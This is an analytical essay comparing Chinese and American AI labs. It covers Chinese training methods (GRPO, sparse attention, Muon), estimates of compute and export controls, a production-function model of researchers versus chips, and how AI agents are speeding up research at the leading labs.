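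Chinese labs also keep up by attempting less. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai's flagship models handle only text, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers with a huge variety of needs. Focusing on fewer skills makes it easier to do well on them, which is sensible for a smaller company, but human-level AI has to be good at almost everything. On Epoch's test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

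R1 is the most famous case of following, but DeepSeek had to work out its own training method. OpenAI had shown what o1 could do but hadn't published how it trained the model. DeepSeek described its method in detail, and Moonshot published a similar one on the same day. If releasing a reasoning model after o1 makes DeepSeek a follower, then Anthropic was a slower one, since it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a month after R1.

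### Three methods from Chinese labs

**Learning without a second model.** DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in early 2024 and later used it to train R1. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The raw score isn't enough, because a correct answer to an easy problem teaches less than a correct answer to a hard one. The usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, therefore trains a second model to predict how well the first will do. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which is often about as large as the first and so uses a lot of memory and computing power.

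GRPO removes the second model. The main model answers the same problem several times, and the training program compares each answer with the average of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets two right, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

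Researchers outside China quickly adopted GRPO, including those at Nvidia and at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which used it for its open models. DeepSeek took an existing idea, comparing an answer with the average of other attempts, and turned it into a simple method that worked on large models.

In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced its version of sparse attention, which lets a language model read only the relevant parts of a text. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it. After a 100,000-token document, that means 100,000 comparisons for the next token and slightly more for each later one. The total computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

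DeepSeek added a small component that uses little compute to score the relevance of every earlier token. The model then keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and runs full attention only on those, about 2% of the total in this example. The component still has to score the whole document, so the overall saving in compute is less than 98%. DeepSeek cut the price of using its model by more than half when it introduced the method.

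Z.ai, another Chinese lab, also adopted DeepSeek's published method and improved on it within a year. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a modified version that needs less processing, making it practical to take in longer documents. American researchers had been experimenting with sparse attention since at least 2019, so DeepSeek's contribution was again a version that worked well in a large commercial model.

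**Fewer training steps.** Moonshot's best-known contribution builds on an American idea. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each training step. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon, which sets the changes for a whole matrix of weights together. It averages recent changes into a matrix that can be written as UΣVᵀ, then uses only UVᵀ. Dropping Σ keeps a few strong directions from dominating the change.

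Jordan's group had tested Muon on small models. In early 2025, Moonshot made two adjustments for larger ones. It shrank the weights slightly at every step to stop them from growing continually, and it rescaled the changes to the weights to suit tables of different shapes. Moonshot reported that Muon reached the same quality as AdamW with about 52% of the computing power.

Moonshot then ran into a new problem with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism grew so large that they could have ruined the training run. Moonshot added a check after each step that shrinks the responsible weights whenever those numbers pass a limit. It trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the error.

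The 52% figure probably doesn't hold everywhere. If it did, Muon would be worth almost as much as doubling a lab's training chips. Later in 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found that much of the advantage disappears when AdamW is tuned carefully. At 1.2 billion parameters, methods like Muon were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

These three cases contradict the claim that Chinese labs only copy. They fit a milder version of that claim quite well, since in each case a lab took a known idea, made it work at scale and lowered the cost. That kind of work could matter a great deal for human-level AI if the remaining obstacles are mostly about cost, but it matters less if someone has to find an entirely new approach.

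The public record is also an unreliable guide to which country's labs invent more. The leading American labs publish very little, which makes Chinese labs look relatively more inventive. But American labs may also use Chinese methods without disclosing it, which would hide some of China's influence.

### From catching up to overtaking

Following takes less work than leading, because a leader also has to try the ideas that fail. A gap of three months therefore does not mean that one good model would put China ahead. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model and only one works. A lab trying them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, while a rival that knows which one worked needs one. Even a vague hint, such as a demonstration that long reasoning helps, rules out many dead ends.

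Some evidence for this comes from other industries. In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products and found that imitating one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Imitators had to redo much of the work themselves, which limited their savings. The products were mostly chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, so the exact percentages may not apply to AI.

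A simple model shows why a steady gap is hard to interpret. Suppose a Chinese lab improves by v points a year through its own ideas, and also closes a fraction k of the gap each year by learning from the leader. If the gap is G points and stays the same size, then:

leader's yearly progress = v + k × G

Epoch's figures are 14 points of progress a year and a gap of 8 points. If the lab learns nothing from the leader (k = 0), it makes all 14 points of progress by itself and is as inventive as the leader. If k is 0.5, it makes 10 of them itself, and if k is 1, only 6. The gap is the same in all three cases. The difference would appear only when the lab caught up, because it would then have nobody to learn from. A lab that makes 6 points a year by itself would fall behind again as soon as the American labs had another good idea.

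Nobody has measured k, but it is clearly above zero, because every lab reads its rivals' papers and tries their products, and followers can also learn through distillation. American labs can learn from Chinese ones too, since they can read DeepSeek's papers. We therefore can't judge from the size of the gap alone whether a Chinese lab could lead.

Followers sometimes overtake leaders. OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer and then moved ahead of Google. Anthropic released its first Claude model months after ChatGPT, and on December 3, 2026, it had the highest score on Raschka's index. Google looked slow in 2023 but held the top three places on Arena in late November 2026. The lead has changed so often that a lab that is behind today won't necessarily stay behind. But all of these companies had access to enormous numbers of chips, and Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3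 at OpenAI.

A Chinese lab has already led on a single skill. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last week of November it had fallen to 23rd, and the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, in ninth.

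## Can more researchers make up for less computing power?

China probably doesn't have enough researchers today to make up for its shortage of computing power. Judging by NeurIPS authors, it has about 1.2 times as many top AI researchers as the United States, but it has only about a sixteenth of the computing power for training models. There is very little data on how well researchers can substitute for chips in AI research. If they substitute easily, China could match American research output with about three times as many researchers as the United States has, but if they don't, no number of researchers would be enough.

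### How many chips does China have?

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it can be misleading. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e but is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

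The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and would have the equivalent of 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. The estimate counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The rented share is about 1 million of the 4.6 million.

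*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, used two methods and reached a lower figure. It first added up supply, counting about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, roughly the same amount of smuggled chips, and larger amounts of Chinese-made chips and rented compute. The total was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so IFP's later estimate falls just inside the range.

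A companion ChinaTalk article started from demand, estimating that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds and other services in China keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If the chips running these services work 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e for them, and training adds 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of China's AI chips are in use at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable for that last share, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

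Estimates of the American advantage vary even more, mostly because they compare different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counts large AI computing systems. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's estimates of where new chips have gone since 2022, and the Hudson Institute quotes IFP on how many chips each side makes.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Source |
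|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers, 2025 | 5 to 1 (75% and 15% of the world total) | Pilz and colleagues |
| New AI compute, 2022 to June 2026 | more than 7 to 1 (72% and under 10%) | Banyan Hill, citing Epoch AI |
| Training compute, October 2026 | about 16 to 1 | ServerNews, citing IFP |
| AI chip production in 2026, United States and Huawei | between 43 and 111 to 1 | Hudson Institute, citing IFP |

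The production ratio is the largest because China makes few advanced chips but buys, smuggles and rents many more. IFP's 16 to 1 can't describe all the chips each country uses, because sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100e, and ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI count of only 20 million worldwide. For compute of all kinds, about 7 to 1 is more plausible, and Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, gives the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

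America's advantage in computing power is growing, according to Epoch AI's count. The United States received about 60% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The largest data centers also differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e. The researchers used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment and work out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the chips could use. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. Epoch AI's data show that a Google site in Nebraska was already that large in August 2024, and that the capacity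 of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since then.

### Why China can't simply make more

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, has to use light with a much longer wavelength. It draws very fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, and each exposure can introduce errors.

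Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26% of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometer process work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to make about 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of working ones.

Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The US has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

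Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now. These figures imply that Huawei's domestic memory supply would support about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia produces in 2028 (1 ÷ (11 × 9)). If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would reach about 11%.

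Foreign chips fill much of the gap. IFP estimates that American-designed chips will provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would have been about a third of China's compute. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, normally used for gaming and design, because those cards fall just under the export limits.

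Renting is an even easier way around the rules. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. IFP expects China's rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, almost a third of its total. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of American compute. The range is wide because outsiders know so little about these rentals.

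Washington could greatly increase or reduce China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States approved some H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Restrictions on renting compute would reduce China's supply. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tighter American rules for rented compute in Asia and on delayed releases at Zhipu.

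### Plenty of electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times America's 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. He also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-center capacity.

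That last estimate is also a good reason to doubt his conclusion, since it means China has far more power available than its chips can use. Horinger's chips draw 170 megawatts. A site with the same equipment but as much compute as Colossus 2 would need about 2.4 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the capacity China added in 2025. It would also need about 1.6 million Huawei chips. If a recent Nvidia chip equals about 2.5 H100e, the figure ChinaTalk gives, that is three to seven times what IFP expects Huawei to make in 2026.

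Cheap power makes inefficient chips more usable. Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of energy as Chinese chips, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would have only 40% of the compute. A country with spare power can compensate by running a larger site, if it has enough chips to fill it. Electricity could become decisive if chips became plentiful in China while American data centers were still waiting for power, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

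### Sixteen times the compute, thirteen months ahead

IFP also estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself give American models a lead of about 13 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). Distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of that gap, leaving a lead of 6.5 months.

For a 16-fold advantage to be worth 13 months, the leaders' effective compute must grow about 13-fold a year:

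yearly growth = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13

Physical compute doesn't grow that fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's figure of about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. At that rate, American labs would have used a sixteenth of their present training compute about 21 months ago.

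Better algorithms can account for the difference. In a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying that gain by the fivefold growth in physical compute gives 14, close to the required 13. Ho's team gave a range of five to 14 months for the halving time, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 10 to 15 months.

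If this reading of the estimate is right, the estimate already assumes that Chinese researchers use methods as good as American ones. A Chinese lab with today's best methods and a sixteenth of today's American compute would match an American lab of 13 months ago, which had more compute but worse methods. If the Chinese lab's methods were worse than today's best, it would be more than 13 months behind.

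IFP's estimate for distillation is the least certain part. The remaining 6.5 months is also the gap IFP measured between actual models, so IFP seems to attribute to distillation everything the chip count doesn't explain. That could include clever engineering, better data or uncounted rented chips.

That unexplained part also depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. With the same yearly growth, a sevenfold American advantage would imply a lead of about nine months, and a fivefold advantage would imply about 7.5 months. Distillation and all other factors would then have to account for only one to three months.

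Chinese labs can stay close with so few chips because even a huge advantage in computing power gives a fairly short lead, with each doubling worth only about three months. The same figures limit how much talent can be helping China now. If we take the 16 to 1 ratio at face value, everything that helps Chinese labs beyond equal methods, including distillation, is worth about 6.5 months, or as much as having four times their present chips.

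### A formula for research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, with researchers and compute given equal weight, it is

research output = (½ × researchers^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, where extra drivers add nothing without more trucks. At σ = 1, output is the square root of the product of researchers and compute, so a lab with half as much of one input can produce the same output with twice as much of the other. Above 1, a lab can do without most of one input if it has enough of the other.

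If we set American researchers, compute and output to 1, China has 1.2 for researchers, based on the NeurIPS counts, and 1/16 for compute. At σ = 2, for example, r is 0.5 and China's output is (½ × √1.2 + ½ × √(1/16))² ≈ 0.45. The table also shows what China's output would be if it had four times as many researchers as the United States, which is roughly the ratio of their populations.

| Elasticity (σ) | China's output with 1.2 times the researchers | With 4 times the researchers | Researchers needed to match the United States |
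|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.27 | about 3 times as many |

China's current advantage in researchers makes little difference in any row. Without it, output at σ = 1 would be 0.25 instead of 0.27. A fourfold advantage would matter a lot if researchers could easily replace chips. But when σ is below 1, compute alone sets a limit on output, and at σ = 0.5 that limit is 0.125 however many researchers China trains.

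The equal weights are arbitrary and probably overstate China's output. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, notes in its 2025 essay *Why America Wins* that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labor. If the weights are proportional to this spending, China's output at σ = 1 falls from 0.27 to about 0.10. But some of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so the right weights for research are probably between the two.

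Labs also need compute to turn research into a finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. Even if Chinese researchers discovered as much as American ones, their labs would have less compute to use those discoveries to train a model.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for AI labs. It used data on staff, wages and research compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, while a lab that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change that ratio.

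In the main version of their model, they found that researchers and compute are strong substitutes, with σ well above 1. In the alternative version, they found that σ is about 0, which makes the two strong complements. In the table, the first result means China could make up much of its compute disadvantage with more researchers, and the second means it could make up none of it.

The two results differ because the main version counts raw computing power, while the alternative accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Suppose a lab goes from 1,000 units of compute to 10,000, while a useful experiment goes from needing one unit to needing 100. The lab has ten times as much compute but can run only 100 such experiments, down from 1,000. In raw terms, the lab seems to have bought lots of cheap compute in place of people. Measured in frontier experiments, however, compute has become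 scarcer and more expensive, and the lab hasn't replaced it with people.

The answer depends on whether the results of small experiments hold for large models. Thousands of researchers with modest budgets can make rapid progress if ideas that work on small models nearly always work on large ones, but often they don't. The Muon optimizer's advantage over its well-tuned rival shrank as models grew, so a lab that had tested it only on small models would have overestimated its benefit for large ones. Small tests can still rule out many bad ideas, so an elasticity of zero, which would mean that researchers can't substitute for computing power at all, seems too pessimistic.

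Whitfill and Wu warn that good data on wages and research compute are scarce, and they plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity better. Other work assumes a value. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the elasticity between different research tasks below 1 and leaves experimental compute out of its model.

Chinese labs' hiring may be another clue. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Relative to compute, researchers are therefore about 13 times cheaper for a Chinese lab than for an American one (8 × 1.6 = 12.8).

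At σ = 2, a lab trying to keep its costs down would respond to those prices by employing about 160 times as many researchers per unit of compute (12.8² ≈ 160). DeepSeek would fit that pattern only if it had about 1/3,000 of Anthropic's compute, and its actual disadvantage is far smaller. It has stayed small in a country with many AI researchers, which suggests that extra people wouldn't have helped it much without more chips. DeepSeek is only one company, its headcount includes people who aren't researchers, and its founder may prefer small teams. Still, its small size fits a low elasticity better than a high one.

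Compute also affects where researchers want to work. Wang points out that many Chinese researchers move to America partly because they get far more compute there. A chip shortage can therefore leave China with fewer researchers to make up for it.

### Putting the chips in one place

*Why America Wins* argues that a country's total compute matters less than how much of it a single project can use. The essay puts the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, but each country's chips were split among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.

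In an essay, the AI Futures Project imagined that China would start combining its chips in 2026 and put 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. America's fivefold advantage would shrink to between 1.5 and 2, a lead of only two to three months at 13-fold yearly growth. The group still expected America to stay ahead, and it presented the scenario as a cautious case in which China pooled nearly all its chips and the United States hardly any.

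Pooling compute would help a Chinese lab far more than any plausible increase in its number of researchers, since going from 1% of the world's compute to 10% would give it ten times as much. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related point that China doesn't need as many chips as America as long as it has enough for the largest training runs. CSIS thought China could match a run on 100,000 chips and possibly ones several times larger, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued.

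The numbers have become less favorable to China since the essay appeared. China has received less than 10% of new AI compute since 2022. If China now had 10% of the world total and pooled two-thirds of that, an American company with 15% to 20% of the world total would still have about two to three times as much, an advantage worth roughly four to five months. As of November 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still building rival models.

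Chips that belong to one project can also be hard to use together. They constantly exchange results during a training run, so having them in one place with fast connections helps a great deal. China's chips come from different makers and are in many data centers, and a good share of them are abroad. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and found that Chinese developers had trained more than 90% of 130 language models on Western hardware. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. A pooled project could spread its smaller experiments over many sites more easily than it could spread one giant training run.

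The essay is less convincing on talent. It describes a situation in which AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every worker as good as the best humans, yet research speeds up only 25-fold. It concludes, "On this scale, China's 2-4x talent advantage barely even registers." But a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if each had the same effect, each would speed up research by about 38%. Four times the talent would then make research 1.9 times as fast for a country with equal compute, which is a significant gain. The true figure would be somewhat lower because part of the 25-fold gain comes from the workers' higher quality. But the first few doublings should help more than the last ones, which would raise the figure, because compute becomes a tighter limit as the workforce grows.

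The essay's better argument is that good ideas don't stay secret. If China had twice as many brilliant researchers, American labs would soon use many of their discoveries, and on far more chips.

### Does scarcity make labs more inventive?

People who are optimistic about China often argue that limited computing power has forced its labs to become more efficient. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, cited DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's linear attention as examples of work done under compute limits. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, a saving that a lab with unlimited chips would have less reason to pursue.

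This is probably partly true. Firms with plenty of money do waste it, and a method that halves the cost of training matters more to a lab that can't buy more chips. The AI Futures Project questions DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency by comparing its famous $6 million training budget with a "real cost" of about $1.6 billion. That comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek uses its hardware inefficiently, because the first figure is roughly the rental cost of one final training run and the second is an estimate of the total cost of the company's servers.

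But the efficiency gains would have to be very large. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to catch up: improve algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or learn from their models. Only the first could put it ahead. If algorithms improve at Ho's rate of 2.8-fold a year, a Chinese lab would need methods about 2.7 years ahead of America's to make up for a 16-fold compute disadvantage through better algorithms alone.

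Leaks make such a lead very hard to build. Suppose scarcity and talent together let Chinese labs improve their algorithms 8-fold a year (about 2.8²), while American labs managed 2.8-fold on their own and copied every Chinese advance after six months. The Chinese labs would never be more than about 2.8 times as efficient, because that is all they could gain in six months (√8 ≈ 2.8). That lead is worth about 1.5 doublings, and offsetting the 16-fold disadvantage would take four. If a Chinese lab stopped publishing, American labs would need longer to copy its methods, but other Chinese labs would lose access to them too.

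## Does human talent matter less once AI does much of the research?

AI agents now do much of the routine work at the leading American labs, but people still come up with most of the important ideas. This makes very good researchers more valuable, because each can direct many agents, and large numbers of ordinary researchers less valuable. China's advantage is mainly in numbers. If agents learn to come up with the ideas too, the lab with the best model and the most chips will gain the most, and China's larger talent pool will hardly matter.

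### Turning chips into researchers

Training a researcher takes many years, but a lab can start another copy of an AI agent whenever it has free chips. A lab with capable agents can therefore turn compute into research labor. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the feedback loop this could start, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model takes over part of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and speeds up the one after that.

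Automation also weakens one of China's advantages, the lower pay of its researchers. By the estimates in the previous section, Chinese labs pay their staff about an eighth of what American labs pay, but their compute costs about 60% more. If an American lab pays a researcher *w* and spends *a* on that person's AI agents, it spends *w* + *a* in total. A Chinese lab using the same agents spends *w*/8 + 1.6*a*.

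| Spending on agents, as a multiple of American pay | Chinese lab's cost, compared with the American lab's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 101% |
| 5 | 135% |
| 10 | 147% |

The American lab spends less once agents cost about one and a half times as much as the American researcher. Spending on agents may already be above that level for some researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, or almost $900,000 over a full year, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. These figures are based on list prices, which probably overstate OpenAI's cost of running its own models, but the median had risen 62% in a month.

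### How much AI has sped up research

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. But writing code is only part of research, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

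Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). People were involved in every task Anthropic measured. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

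METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic's progress would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so progress was about 1.6 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it.

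Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, and some answers suggested that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight. People answered them with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times faster just because some of its staff do.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

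The speed-up also has other possible explanations. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. AI is probably making Anthropic's research faster, but perhaps by much less than 1.6 times.

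### Agents on tests and agents at work

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

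The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

Agents do much worse on the work researchers actually give them. At OpenAI, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Agents also need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now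 complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

Naam estimates that AI agents can reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 to 41 times longer, partly because of whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, probably because real tasks are messier. The trend is also hard to judge from company data, since researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

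### Who has the ideas?

AI agents are weakest at inventing new methods, the part of research for which labs most need exceptional people. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

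CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, gave AI agents two research questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers graded the resulting papers and rejected both. The rejections probably weren't just bad luck, because a second agent system made the same kinds of mistakes. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the project's method as a way to test companies' claims about self-improvement.

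METR has also compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. People were the better value at budgets above $3,300, and possibly at lower ones.

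The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI ideas usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal. The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Agents could save people much of that work even without better ideas, as long as they can test an idea with few resources and report honestly when it fails.

The models in these three tests are already out of date, and OpenAI's researchers have more recent experience. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining team credited people with every idea it considered central, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another said their own idea began working well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring teams still credited people with all the ideas they named.

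According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of its decisions about research direction. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience, because one decision to try a new kind of model can matter more than a hundred decisions about which experiment to run next.

### If good judgment stays scarce

If agents do a share s of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

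speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 40% of the research work, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If it does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and people spend all their time on the remaining tenth. Each person's output is then ten times what it was, so a lab gains much more than before from hiring one more researcher with good judgment.

This is the more favorable case for China, but its labs would need enough chips to run the agents. If a good researcher can keep 50 agents busy, an American lab with chips for 50,000 agents could use 1,000 such researchers, while a Chinese lab with a seventh as many chips could use only about 143. Hiring more people wouldn't help the Chinese lab much, though a large talent pool would let it choose those 143 from more candidates. That could be a real advantage if some researchers have much better judgment than others and labs can identify them.

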